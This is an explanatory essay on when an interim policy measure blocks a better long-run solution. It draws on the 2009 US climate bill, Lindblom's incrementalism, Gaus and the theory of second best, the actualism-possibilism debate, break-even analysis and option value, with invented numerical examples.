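# When an interim measure blocks a better long-run solution

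## What it means for an interim measure to block a better solution

People who want a large change in law or technology often have to decide first whether to accept a small one. The small measure would do some good, and the full solution is years away or lacks majority support. Some people accept the small measure and expect it to lead to the large one. Others refuse it because they expect it to reduce the public pressure that the large one needs. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have studied this second concern, and a 2009 US climate bill illustrates it.

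### The 2009 climate bill

Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey introduced the American Clean Energy and Security Act in May 2009. It would have created a national cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total greenhouse gas emissions (the cap), issues permits up to that limit and lets companies trade them. The cap would have fallen to 17 percent below the 2005 level in 2020 and 83 percent below it in 2050. Industry would have received about 85 percent of the permits free. The House of Representatives passed the bill 219 to 212 on June 26, 2009.

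TheClean.org, a grassroots coalition for an economy based on renewable energy, opposed the bill. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2016) quote the coalition's statement in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, a study of how today's policy agreements shape tomorrow's. The coalition wrote that President Obama would probably sign the bill with great fanfare, and asked what the public would conclude: "Will they see it as a 'win'—that the problem is solved?" It also asked how anyone would mobilize people for the later steps if the official message was that Congress had passed "landmark" legislation. The worry about that word was reasonable, since Krupp (2009), writing for the Environmental Defense Fund on the day of the House vote, praised the bill as "landmark legislation" in *House Passes Most Important Environmental And Energy Legislation in U.S. History*.

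Others opposed the bill for different reasons. Carbon Tax Center's *Action Alert Overhaul or Scrap ACESA* (2009) warned of "vested interests that would block future reforms", since the free permits would be worth a lot of money to the firms that held them. It also objected that the bill would take away the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act and would override stronger state laws. Common Dreams (2009) reported that more than a dozen groups, including Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace USA, called the bill "counterproductive" as well as inadequate.

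Many supporters agreed that the bill was too weak. Green America (2009) said there was "a long way to go" but welcomed the House vote as a first step toward building political will. The National Wildlife Federation argued that winning was critical to keeping up momentum, and that the coalition behind the bill would lay the groundwork for a more comprehensive energy policy. The two camps of environmentalists disagreed less about the bill's contents than about how it would affect the next bill's chances.

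Senate Republicans threatened to filibuster the bill for a national cap on greenhouse gases, which meant blocking it by refusing to end debate, and the Senate's leaders never brought it to the floor. In April 2011 the House, under a new majority, voted 255 to 172 to bar the Environmental Protection Agency from regulating greenhouse gases, but that bill also failed to become law. Congress has not enacted a national cap since. It passed large clean energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, then ended many of them early in 2025.

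Limits on emissions came from the agency instead, based on its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The agency rescinded that finding in February 2026, along with the vehicle standards that depended on it. In September, EPA (2026) announced the repeal of most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to rescind the rest. Opponents have challenged the February and September repeals in court, and *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson, 2026) reports that neither case had produced a final decision by early December. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* raises the possibility that the agency could give up climate regulation completely if the courts uphold the repeals.

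These facts are consistent with both views. A supporter of the bill can argue that an act of Congress is harder to undo than an agency's finding, and that the country would now be in the fifteenth year of a falling cap. An opponent can argue that the House of 2011 would have attacked the law before its first cap took effect in 2012, when the public already thought the matter was closed and the agency had already lost its powers. TheClean.org's prediction was about what would happen after the bill was signed, and it was never tested because the bill never became law. Two months after the House vote, more than 300 groups did write to senators asking for a much stronger bill, according to Friends of the Earth's *300+ Groups Ask Senate for Stronger Climate Bill* (2009). But one would expect campaigners to press for changes while a bill is unfinished, so the letter doesn't show whether they would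 have kept up the pressure after it was signed.

An interim measure can block a better solution only if that solution had some chance of happening. Seventeen years without either the weak cap or a strong one is some reason to suspect that a strong cap had little chance. But this is only one case, and the failure in 2009 may itself have discouraged legislators from trying again.

### Terms

An *interim measure* is a partial or temporary step that people adopt while a better solution is unavailable or not yet agreed. The 2009 bill would have been one. A measure intended to be temporary may still last for decades. Buisseret and Bernhardt mention the Barnett formula, which the British government introduced in 1978 as a stopgap for adjusting public spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It was still in use when they wrote almost forty years later.

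The *long-run alternative* is the better solution that the critics say the interim measure blocks. For the Carbon Tax Center, this could be a carbon tax with all the revenue returned to the public. For the groups that wrote to the Senate, it was a tougher version of the same bill. One measure can hurt the first alternative and help the second. For example, a working permit market may make a carbon tax look redundant while giving legislators a cap they can later tighten.

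An interim measure *blocks* a long-run alternative when it makes that alternative less likely, or later, than it would otherwise have been. Britain's Second Reform Act of 1867, in which a Conservative government gave the vote to part of the working class, is a possible example. One historian cited by Buisseret and Bernhardt holds that the Act delayed further reform for nearly 20 years. An interim measure has the opposite effect, a *stepping-stone effect*, when it makes the long-run alternative more likely or brings it sooner, as the National Wildlife Federation hoped the 2009 bill would.

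Both definitions compare the chance of reaching the better solution with and without the interim measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong climate law has a 30 percent chance of passing within twenty years if Congress does nothing now, and a 20 percent chance if Congress passes a weak law. The weak law blocks the strong one because it lowers the strong law's chance of passing by ten percentage points. If the second figure were 40 percent, the weak law would be a stepping stone. A law can easily have both effects at once, by satisfying some voters and encouraging others, and then the right term depends on the net effect.

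The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the interim measure. For the 1867 Act, it is how voting reform would have proceeded if Parliament had left the old franchise alone. Nobody can observe that, so anyone who says the Act caused a delay is relying on an estimate. The 2009 bill was not enacted, so we can observe what happened without it but have to estimate what would have happened with it.

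*Path dependence* describes a process whose later outcomes depend on earlier steps. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway to a gauge he knew from colliery tramways, other builders copied him, and more than half of the world's railways now have that gauge. *Lock-in* is a narrower idea, a state that is very hard or impossible to leave, even for a better one. A country that came to prefer a wider gauge, for example, would have to relay its track and replace its trains. Politics has its own sources of path dependence. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's formal model of partial reform, the main one is that each agreement becomes the status quo against which legislators judge the next proposal. None of this is bad in itself, because interim measures that lead to better solutions rely on path dependence as much as those that block them.

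An interim measure can delay a better solution or block it permanently, so that the chance of achieving it never recovers. If the historian is right about 1867, the Act only delayed wider suffrage, since Parliament extended the vote again in 1884. Delay can still do harm. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so a strong climate law that arrives twenty years late has more of the gas to deal with, and some of the harm it might have prevented will already have happened.

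The second distinction is between an interim measure that could block a better solution and one that does. TheClean.org described how a weak law could reduce the pressure for a strong one. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite its statement as evidence that campaigners think this far ahead. It is good evidence of that, but not evidence that the pressure would have dropped.

People do act on the weaker claim. In 1969 the British Labour government tried to restrict the voting rights of hereditary peers in the House of Lords and weaken the chamber's power to delay legislation. Michael Foot and other Labour members who wanted to abolish the Lords helped defeat the plan. Foot feared that a reformed chamber would gain "greater legitimacy and longevity". The reform might have entrenched the Lords further, but the abolitionists gave up an assured improvement in the hope of abolition, which still has not happened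 more than half a century later.

### Lindblom's case for small steps

The best-known defense of taking small steps is the political scientist Charles Lindblom's 1959 essay *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. Lindblom criticized the textbook method of making policy, in which officials first settle their goals, then examine every option and pick the best. He thought nobody knows enough to do this. Officials actually compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, choose one, watch the result and choose again, and he argued that they are usually right to do so.

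Part of his argument is that a policy-maker who moves by "a succession of incremental changes" avoids "serious lasting mistakes" (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all*, 2020). The policy-maker knows from earlier steps what similar ones are likely to do, and a small step requires no forecast of how society would respond to an untried system. Each new step also tests the prediction behind the previous one, and if that prediction was wrong, the policy-maker can correct the mistake fairly quickly.

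People who will never share the same values can often support the same modest change. Lindblom's example was the extension of old-age insurance in the United States, which liberals favored because it strengthened federal welfare programs and conservatives favored because it would reduce union demands for private pensions. He used this to argue for small steps, and it does support them. But the conservatives backed the measure partly because they expected it to weaken demand for something else. A broad coalition for an interim measure may include people who want it because they hope no further change will follow.

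Critics have complained from the start that this method is slow and timid, and that it never reaches solutions far from the present arrangement. Lindblom conceded part of this. His table comparing the two methods, reproduced in the University of Utah course notes *Muddling Through*, lists the neglect of important alternative policies as a feature of his own. The method can get stuck like a walker in fog who always steps uphill. The walker will reach the top of the nearest hill and stay there, even if there is a mountain across the valley, because getting to the mountain requires going down first. According to Travelwest's *Incrementalism or muddling through* (2020), Lindblom answered the charge of slowness in 1979 by arguing that many small steps in quick succession can change more than a rare large one. But moving faster doesn't help when reaching a better solution requires making things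 worse first.

Later research has supported Lindblom's criticism more than his remedy. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds stronger evidence than there was in 1959 that individual reasoning is limited and that conflicting preferences affect policy. Lindblom's method has almost disappeared as a complete strategy for making decisions, but its components, such as searching close to the current position and adapting by repeated trial, are thriving in fields like computer science.

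Blocking a better solution is different from failing to lead to it, though people often confuse the two. A small step might lead nowhere and still leave the large one as likely as before, in which case there is no reason to refuse it. Blocking is the more serious objection because Lindblom's whole argument assumes that after each step the next one is still available. If it is, policy-makers lose some time on a mistaken interim measure and learn something from it. But if the measure has given some people a reason to defend it, or has removed a legal power, policy-makers may see the mistake and be unable to correct it.

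### Questions for judging a case

Someone deciding whether to accept an interim measure therefore needs answers to six questions, in order, because each answer narrows the next question.

1. What does the measure block? In 2009 a carbon tax, a tighter cap and the agency's existing powers were all at risk, and a campaigner who cared only about the second had less to fear from a permit market than one who wanted the first.

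2. Compared with what? Defeating a weak bill does not produce a strong one. The comparison is with everything that might follow the defeat, weighted by how likely it is, and that includes many years of nothing.

3. By which mechanism? If voters lose interest, surveys should show it. If permit holders defend their permits, it should show up in lobbying. The loss of the agency's powers needed no forecast at all, because it was in the text of the bill.

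4. How strongly? A fall of one percentage point in the chance of a better law is blocking, and so is a fall of thirty. Only the size of the fall, set against the good that the interim measure does in the meantime, can justify turning the measure down.

5. For how long? Permits that expire after ten years give their holders less to defend than permits that last for ever, and an election can undo some obstacles and not others.

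6. Can a change in the design prevent it? Waxman and Markey could in principle have left the agency's powers and the state laws alone, and the objection about lost powers would have gone away. The free permits were harder to give up. They were among the concessions that had won over Democrats from coal and manufacturing districts, and the bill passed by seven votes.

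## The least-bad option now and the right option over time

Supporters of the 2009 climate bill could fairly say that no stronger bill would have passed the House that summer. This is a case for the bill as the *least-bad option*, the choice with the best immediate results among those available now. Many of the campaigners who opposed the bill could have agreed, because they were asking about the *right option*, the choice that is best once one counts its effects on later choices.

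Finding the least-bad option now requires ranking only the options available today, while finding the right option over time requires ranking whole sequences that include today's choice, the options it leads to, what people choose from those options, and so on. Sometimes the same first step comes top in both rankings, so they don't conflict over what to do now.

### An example with three institutions

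In this example, a country can have or lack each of three institutions: a permit market, a carbon tax, and a dividend that pays every citizen an equal sum. Three digits, in that order, show which institutions it has (1) and which it lacks (0). The values below are invented.

| Arrangement | What the country has | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | None of the three (the status quo) | 4 |
| 100 | Permit market only (the interim reform) | 5 |
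| 010 | Tax only | 3 |
| 001 | Dividend only | 3 |
| 011 | Tax and dividend (the best arrangement) | 9 |
| 110, 101, 111 | Permit market with one or both of the others | 2 |

In this case, a tax and a dividend work well together, but either one alone is worse than nothing. The tax alone raises poor households' bills, and without the tax, the government has to borrow to pay the dividend. The permit market hinders both policies.

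The country can change only one institution at a time. At the start it has four options: do nothing (4), adopt the permit market (5), adopt the tax (3) or adopt the dividend (3). The permit market is the least-bad option and the only change that improves on doing nothing.

The country can reach the best arrangement from the status quo in two steps. Adopting the tax lowers its score from 4 to 3, and adding the dividend raises it to 9, so the dip is 1. With the permit market in place, the country needs three steps, because all three institutions differ from the best arrangement. The easiest route is to repeal the permit market, adopt the tax and then add the dividend, which takes the score from 5 to 4, then 3, then 9, a dip of 2. (Adopting the tax before repealing the permit market would lower the score to 2.) The interim reform gained one point but doubled the loss people must accept to reach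 the best arrangement. A legislature that accepts only improvements would never move past the permit market, because any single change from there makes things worse.

We can rank sequences by adding up the values over four terms of government, assuming the country makes at most one change at the start of each term.

| Sequence | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 | Term 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
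| Tax, then dividend | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 30 |
| Permit market, repeal, tax, dividend | 5 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Permit market, then no change | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| No change at all | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tax, then no change | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The best sequence begins with a step that makes the country worse off than doing nothing. The permit market is ahead 5 to 3 after one term but behind 10 to 12 after two, so a government that expects to lose the next election has a reason to choose the permit market. In this example, that choice delays the best arrangement from the second term to the fourth but doesn't rule it out, provided that legislators are willing to make things worse twice in a row.

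The ranking of options now and the ranking over time agree if the institutions don't affect one another. Suppose the permit market adds 1 to the value of the status quo, the tax adds 2 and the dividend adds 2, whatever else the country has. The best arrangement is to have all three, and every improvement is a step towards it. The rankings also agree if the best arrangement is out of reach. If the dividend is ruled out for good, the permit market is the best the country can get, now or later. The rankings differ when the interim step lengthens the path to a much better arrangement that people would otherwise have reached.

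Much of this depends on the rule that the legislature can make only one change at a time. If it could pass the tax and the dividend in a single law, it would avoid the dip. The permit market would still do some harm, because the law would have to make three changes instead of two.

### Local gains and a distant ideal

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus called this problem "The Choice". In *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, a reply to critics of his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, he imagines a society that provides public goods through a bureaucracy and leaves private goods, incomes and jobs to the market. Its reformers score it 50 for justice and their ideal 100. The ideal keeps the market for private goods but lets voters decide on public goods, incomes and jobs. If the reformers replace the bureaucracy with votes on public goods, society looks more like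 the ideal, but the rich may control those votes, and the score falls to 40. If they have officials set incomes instead, the score rises to 60, but the country gains a powerful class of experts that has no place in the ideal. The reformers must choose between making society more just now and accepting a less just society for now to move closer to the ideal.

Gaus borrowed the structure from a model in evolutionary biology, in which each of N genes interacts with K others. When K is zero, a small change in the genes makes a small change in fitness, and repeated improvements lead to the highest peak. When every gene affects every other, neighboring combinations can differ greatly in fitness, and there are many small peaks. The climate example is a small version of this second case, since the value of each institution depends on the other two. Gaus argued that as institutions and their interactions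 multiply, reformers become almost certain to face the Choice.

People also know more about one side of the Choice than the other. Reformers can estimate the 40 and the 60 because both societies are one change away from their own, but nobody has seen the society rated 100. Gaus expected people who got near the ideal to drastically revise their opinion of it.

Some philosophers think reformers can do without the ideal. The economist Amartya Sen argued that one can tell that Mount McKinley is higher than Kilimanjaro without knowing that Everest is the highest of all. Wiens (2014) recounts this argument in *Against Ideal Guidance*, along with the main reply, which John Simmons gave in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). Simmons argued that a climber who wants to stand on the highest summit has to know where it is, or may get stuck on a lesser one. He therefore wanted people to judge a reform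 by whether it leads towards full justice, as well as by the injustice it removes today. He accepted that some injustices are too grave to leave in place for the sake of a distant goal.

Sen and Simmons disagree partly about whether a series of improvements always leads to the best option. If it does, then, as Wiens (2017) explains in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, Sen is right that nobody needs to identify the best option in advance. In the climate example, there are two outcomes that no single step can improve on, and a country that only compares its next step with its current position will end up at the worse one.

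When an ideal is out of reach, the common compromise of getting as close to it as possible may not be the best choice. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in 1956 with the *theory of second best*. *Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens 2015) explains it with a small economy that grows apples, bananas and coconuts. A pound of apples costs $3 to produce and sells for $3. A coconut costs $1.50 to produce, but a monopolist sells it for $3. Shoppers therefore treat one more coconut as worth one more pound of apples. As a result, the economy grows too few coconuts, since it could grow two for the cost of that pound.

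Lipsey and Lancaster proved that when one condition of the best arrangement stays unmet, meeting as many of the others as possible does not necessarily give the best result still available. If nobody can break up the coconut monopoly, for example, keeping the apple and banana markets efficient may not be the best policy. A tax on apples would be inefficient in a perfect market, but here it might push shoppers towards the coconuts that the country should be growing.

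The climate example has the same feature. If the dividend can never pass, a tax alone matches the best arrangement on two of the three institutions but is worth 3, while the permit market alone matches it on none and is worth 5. A campaigner who insisted on the available option closest to the best arrangement would leave the country worse off than if it had done nothing.

Wiens shows that Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem applies only if some part of the ideal itself will stay unfulfilled. Several philosophers have used it to argue that ideals make bad targets whenever the real world differs from the conditions the ideal assumes, but the theorem doesn't support that conclusion. Someone who expects to achieve the whole ideal can still aim for it. But achieving only most of it may be worse than changing nothing, so people who ask others to give up something now for an ideal need evidence that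 they are likely enough to reach it. In *Against Ideal Guidance*, Wiens goes further and argues that ideals give no guidance on which principles to aim for in an unjust world.

### How far ahead reformers can see

Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, partly agrees with Simmons. Reformers who solve one problem at a time can make things worse in two ways. First, the solutions may combine badly, which Barrett calls *combinatorial complexity*. Generous welfare programs and open borders might each make a country more just, but together they might overload the programs. Second, the order of reforms can matter, even if the country would be better off with both. Some evidence suggests that opening the borders first might reduce public support for the welfare programs. Barrett calls this *transitional complexity*, and blocking is a case of it.

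Barrett defines progress towards an ideal as getting there sooner or with a higher probability, which is the reverse of blocking as defined earlier. Speed and probability can conflict, since a revolution might be quick if it works but unlikely to work. He also points out a weakness in models like Gaus's, in which a society counts as closer to the ideal when its institutions look more like the ideal ones. A reform can copy one feature of the ideal and provoke a backlash that makes the rest unreachable. The three-institution example has a similar fault, because repealing the permit market counts as a step like any other, even though by then firms own permits and will fight to keep them.

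So far this supports Simmons. But the complexity that makes it risky to ignore the long run also makes the long run hard to predict. Economists can check a forecast about the minimum wage against what happens when a government raises it. They know less about the effects of changing the minimum wage and the corporate tax rate together, because errors about each carry over into the estimate of how they interact. For a wholly redesigned economy, they have almost nothing to check a forecast against. Errors also accumulate over time, because each prediction builds on the one before, and unforeseen inventions and wars add more errors.

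Someone who gives up a present gain for the sake of an ideal has to know which arrangements people can reach, which of those is best, and which steps today lead to it. Barrett thinks we know none of these well enough, and he would rather make institutions better at improving themselves.

In reply, Carroll, another political philosopher, has defended a place for ideals. People who plan with an ideal in mind have several imperfect ways of coping with complexity, and Carroll thinks that together they are enough. A harder problem is that the best arrangement changes as technology and society change. Carroll concedes that this rules out planning around a fixed ideal but argues that people could still plan around one they keep revising.

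A provisional ideal can help reformers decide which questions to ask about a proposal. It is a weaker reason to turn down a sure gain, because the people who give up the gain expect to revise the ideal later, and steps towards the old ideal may lead away from the new one.

Most disputes about interim measures concern something much smaller than an ideal society, such as abolishing the House of Lords or passing a tougher climate bill. Barrett's doubts about whether we can know what to aim for have less force in such cases, but his doubts about whether we can know how to get there remain. It is easy to describe a strong climate law and very hard to predict whether Congress will pass one in the next twenty years. In the example, the 9 may be a good estimate, but the assumption that the legislature will adopt an unpopular tax and then the dividend is weak.

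### What people could do and what they would do

A country that adopts the tax and then stops gets 12, the worst total in the table. Should it judge the tax by the 30 points it could lead to, or by what the legislature would actually do next? Philosophers have argued about this for decades, usually with the example of Professor Procrastinate.

Holly Smith introduced the example of the procrastinating professor in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave a well-known version in 1986. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) describes a graduate student who is about to apply for jobs and asks the professor to comment on a paper. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student gets a first-rate job. If the professor declines, someone else writes mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate job. If the professor agrees and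 never writes them, the student gets no job. The professor is able to write the comments but, after agreeing, would never get around to it.

*Possibilists* hold that the professor should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action available. *Actualists* hold that the professor should decline, because declining would in fact lead to a better outcome than agreeing. Both count later effects, so neither is simply choosing the least-bad option in the sense used here. They disagree about which sequences of actions to count when looking for the right one.

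Possibilism can recommend acts that lead to disaster. Even if the student would be ruined without the comments, and the comments will never come, a possibilist has to say that the professor should agree. Possibilists reply that the professor's duty is to agree and write, with a separate, conditional duty to decline if the comments won't get written. Actualism has the opposite problem, because it lets people escape duties by being unreliable. The encyclopedia's example is a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. An actualist has to say that he should kill the one, although he could easily kill nobody.

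Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they thought the answer depends on which options are being compared. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a blog post, quotes their distinction between evaluating options and choosing which set of options to evaluate. If the options are saying yes and saying no, the professor ought to say no. If the options are complete plans, the professor ought to say yes and write. These verdicts seem contradictory because the professor can't follow both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that if the professor did say yes and write, it would no longer be true that saying yes leads to nothing, so the reason for saying no would disappear.

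On a middle position called *securitism*, a person's options are only the courses of action they can secure by what they intend now. The professor should agree if making a firm plan today would get the comments written, and decline if no resolution made today would last until the weekend. I see no reason to think legislatures keep their resolutions better than professors do, so a governing party that wants the tax and the dividend should ask what it can do now to commit itself to the second step.

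Possibilism doesn't justify a campaigner in refusing a half-measure when the full measure will probably never pass. The full measure is possible, but possibilists ask what the person choosing can do, and campaigners cannot pass laws. What legislators and voters will do is a fact about other people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, securitists think we should hold fixed the parts of our own future that we can't secure, just as we already hold other people's futures fixed. If the campaigner defeats the permit market and the legislature then does nothing, the country gets 16 points instead of 20, even though a different legislature could have delivered 30.

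The dispute matters more when the chooser controls the later steps. A party with a secure majority could adopt both the tax and the dividend. If its leaders say the dividend "will never happen", they are partly describing their own decision.

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Non-ideal accessibility*, takes up this difficulty and replaces "could" with a probability. Countries ought to leave the remaining oil in the ground, she writes, but they probably won't, and moral theory should still include advice for them, such as turning the oil into plastics instead of burning it. She proposes that people are obliged to bring something about only if their chance of success, if they took the action most likely to achieve it, exceeds a threshold that falls as the stakes rise. Someone with a 40 percent chance of finishing a marathon need not run it to raise $1,000 for charity, where the threshold might be 80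 percent, but has to run it if a kidnapper will otherwise kill four friends, where the threshold might be 20 percent. She adds that the reason for a likely failure matters, so unwillingness is not always an excuse.

Her test suits campaigners because it is based on a law's chance of passing if they do their best. If a strong climate law has a 2 percent chance even with everyone working for it, that is a poor reason to turn down a weak one, but a 40 percent chance may be a good reason. But a fixed threshold is too crude for the final decision because it leaves out how strongly the weak law would block the strong one.

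*Effective altruism's underspecification problem* (Timmerman 2019) combines possibilism about which acts are right with actualism about how to decide. On this account, a legislature that could pass the strong law but won't is doing wrong, but a campaigner who expects this and accepts the weak law may still be deciding well.

Actualism applies to accepting a half-measure as much as to refusing one. Supporters of the 2009 bill who expected to come back for more were relying on what campaigners could do after a victory, while TheClean.org asked what they would do. The same test applies to Michael Foot's refusal of Lords reform in 1969. He compared a reformed chamber, as he expected it to develop, with abolition, when he should have compared it with the unreformed chamber as it was likely to develop.

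## Calculating how much blocking would outweigh the interim gain

A campaigner who is sure that a weak climate law would make a strong one less likely may still be right to support the weak law, if it does enough good and reduces the strong law's chances only slightly. The largest acceptable reduction depends mainly on how much better the strong law is. People can often calculate this limit even when they can't estimate the actual reduction.

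Regulators use a similar method, *break-even analysis*, when they can't put a figure on a cost or benefit. They calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision, then ask whether it is likely to be that large. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) gives the example of a project with $60 million of benefits and $55 million of measurable costs. Any further costs would change the decision only if they exceeded $5 million. In a dispute over an interim measure, the unknown quantity is the amount of blocking.

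### The break-even rule

The calculation needs three values and two probabilities:

- W is the value of the long-run alternative.
- I is the good the interim measure does before the alternative could arrive.
- R is the further good it does if the alternative never arrives and the interim measure stays in place.
- p0 is the chance of getting the alternative without the interim measure.
- p1 is the chance of getting it with the interim measure.

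The values are measured from the status quo, which counts as zero. Refusing the interim measure is worth p0 × W. Adopting it brings I for certain, followed by W with probability p1 or R with probability 1 − p1. Adopting is therefore better when

I + (1 − p1)R > (p0 − p1)W

The left side is the good that the interim measure does itself, and the right side is the loss from blocking.

Suppose I is 5, R is 20 and p0 is 30 percent. If W is 100, refusing is worth 30 and adopting is worth 25 + 80p1. These are equal when p1 is 6.25 percent, so the interim measure is a mistake only if it cuts the chance of the long-run solution below 6.25 percent. If W is 1,000, refusing is worth 300 and adopting is worth 25 + 980p1, so the interim measure is a mistake if it cuts that chance below about 28 percent.

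Rearranging the rule gives the largest fall in the chance that is worth accepting:

(I + (1 − p0)R) / (W − R)

The top line, 19 here, is what the interim measure would be worth if it had no effect on the alternative's chances. The bottom line is how much worse off people are with the interim measure than with the alternative.

| Value of the alternative (W) | Largest fall worth accepting | Lowest acceptable p1 |
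|---|---|---|
| 80 | Any fall, even to zero | 0% |
| 100 | 23.75 percentage points | 6.25% |
| 300 | 6.8 points | 23.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 28.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 29.8% |

A weak climate law that cut a strong law's chance of passing from 30 to 20 percent would be worth accepting only if the strong law were worth less than 210.

The rule assumes that people who refuse the interim measure get either the alternative or nothing. But when the 2009 climate bill failed in the Senate, the Environmental Protection Agency kept its powers, so an opponent could fairly have added the expected value of what the agency might do with them to the value of refusing. The rule also assumes that the interim measure leaves W unchanged. If a later carbon tax had to include compensation for permit owners, it would be worth less than the same tax without compensation.

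### When the stakes are high

If W is 1,000, the decision depends on whether p1 is above or below 28 percent, and nobody can measure the chance of a future law that precisely. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 30 percent success rate from a 6.25 percent one would require about 40 comparable reforms with an interim measure and 40 without. Telling 30 percent from 28 percent would require about 8,000 of each.

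Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, defends break-even analysis as a way to decide when a full calculation is impossible. He finds it most helpful when officials can put upper or lower bounds on the unknown quantity. Suppose everyone agrees that a weak law would lower the strong law's chance by zero to ten points. If W is 100, the whole range is below the limit of 23.75 points, so the weak law is worth having. If W is 1,000, the limit of 1.9 points falls inside the range, so the calculation doesn't settle whether the weak law is worth having.

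A stepping-stone effect is calculated in the same way, with the opposite sign. If W is 1,000 and the interim measure raises the chance of the alternative by 1.9 percentage points, the increase is worth about 19. The measure's own value is also 19, so this doubles the case for adopting it. Anyone who would reject the measure over a small risk of blocking because the stakes are so high should, for the same reason, count a small stepping-stone effect in its favour. If someone's best estimate is that the two effects cancel, the measure's own value is reason to adopt it. But evidence that shifts the estimate by two points towards blocking would reverse that decision, so it may be worth looking for such evidence before voting.

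The estimate has to be an average over all the possibilities, and this average can differ from the most likely value. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the weak law has no effect on the strong one and a 10 percent chance that it rules it out. The average p1 is 27 percent. If W is 1,000, that is low enough to justify refusing the weak law, even though the law would probably do no harm. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, warns that agencies are bad at imagining such unlikely disasters, citing officials who failed to foresee that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown.

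### When the interim measure only causes delay

An interim measure can also do harm by delaying the alternative, even if the alternative is certain to arrive eventually. Suppose a strong law would pass in 18 years and be worth 10 a year from then on. A weak law is worth 1 a year until the strong law replaces it. If the weak law delays the strong one by two years, it runs for 20 years and yields 20. The country also loses two years of the strong law, worth 20, so the break-even delay is two years.

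If all years count equally, the interim measure is worth having when the delay is shorter than

T × r / (w − r)

where T is the wait without the interim measure, r is its value per year and w is the alternative's value per year. When the alternative is ten times as good, people should accept a delay of up to one ninth of the original wait. If the strong law were only a year away, they should accept a delay of up to six weeks. Interim measures are easier to justify when the better solution is a long way off, because they have more time to do good before it arrives.

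If the interim measure changes both the date and the chance of the alternative, the loss from blocking is p0W0 − p1W1, where W0 is the alternative's value on the original date and W1 is its value on the later one. Suppose the chance stays at 30 percent but the delay reduces the value from 1,000 to 900. The loss is 30, which exceeds the interim gain of 19, so the interim measure is a mistake unless the extra years in which it operates are worth at least another 11.

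### Option value and irreversibility

The break-even rule treats a refusal as final, but people who turn down an interim measure can sometimes adopt it later, when they know more about the alternative.

In a simple example, a legislature makes decisions in two periods. An interim measure is worth 10 per period. The alternative is available only in period two and is equally likely to be worth 40 or 0. The legislature learns which at the start of period two, and it can have only one policy at a time.

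- If it adopts an irreversible interim measure, it gets 10 in each period, or 20.
- If it waits, it gets nothing in period one. In period two it takes the alternative if that is worth 40, and otherwise adopts the interim measure for 10. The average is 25.
- If it adopts a reversible interim measure, it gets 10 in period one and then has the same choice as if it had waited. The average is 35.

A legislature that valued the alternative at its average of 20 would see no difference between waiting and adopting the irreversible measure. It would undervalue waiting by 5, which is the *option value* of waiting, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. This gain comes from the cases in which the alternative proves worthless and the legislature can still adopt the interim measure.

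Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this idea to environmental economics, using the choice between preserving land and developing it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the mathematical reason. For two options with uncertain values A and B,

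E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

where E means the average. The left side is the average result of choosing after learning the values, and the right side is the result of choosing beforehand. In the example, the left side is the average of 40 and 10, or 25, and the right side is the larger of 20 and 10.

*Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports strong laboratory support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will commit themselves less today.

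An irreversible measure can still be the right choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher never denied this. For example, if the interim measure paid 14 a period, adopting it irreversibly would yield 28 and waiting would yield 27. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an exact rule that acting now is justified only if the gain from acting, compared with never acting, exceeds the value of being able to act later plus the value of learning first. Here the gain is 8, being able to act later is worth nothing without new information, and learning is worth 7, so the measure meets the condition.

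Waiting also loses its advantage if the circumstances change slightly, as the table shows for an interim measure that pays 10.

| Circumstances | Irreversible measure | Waiting | Reversible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| Nobody learns the alternative's value before period two's choice | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| The legislature can learn it only by running the interim measure | 20 | 20 | 35 |
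| The interim measure is on offer only in period one | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| Harm during the wait cuts the alternative's best value from 40 to 30 | 20 | 20 | 35 |

Waiting has option value only if people expect to learn something. When they have to act to learn it, the case for acting is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann's example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill to find out how much is there. A permit market might similarly show how cheaply firms can cut emissions, which would help legislators decide whether a stricter law was worth its cost.

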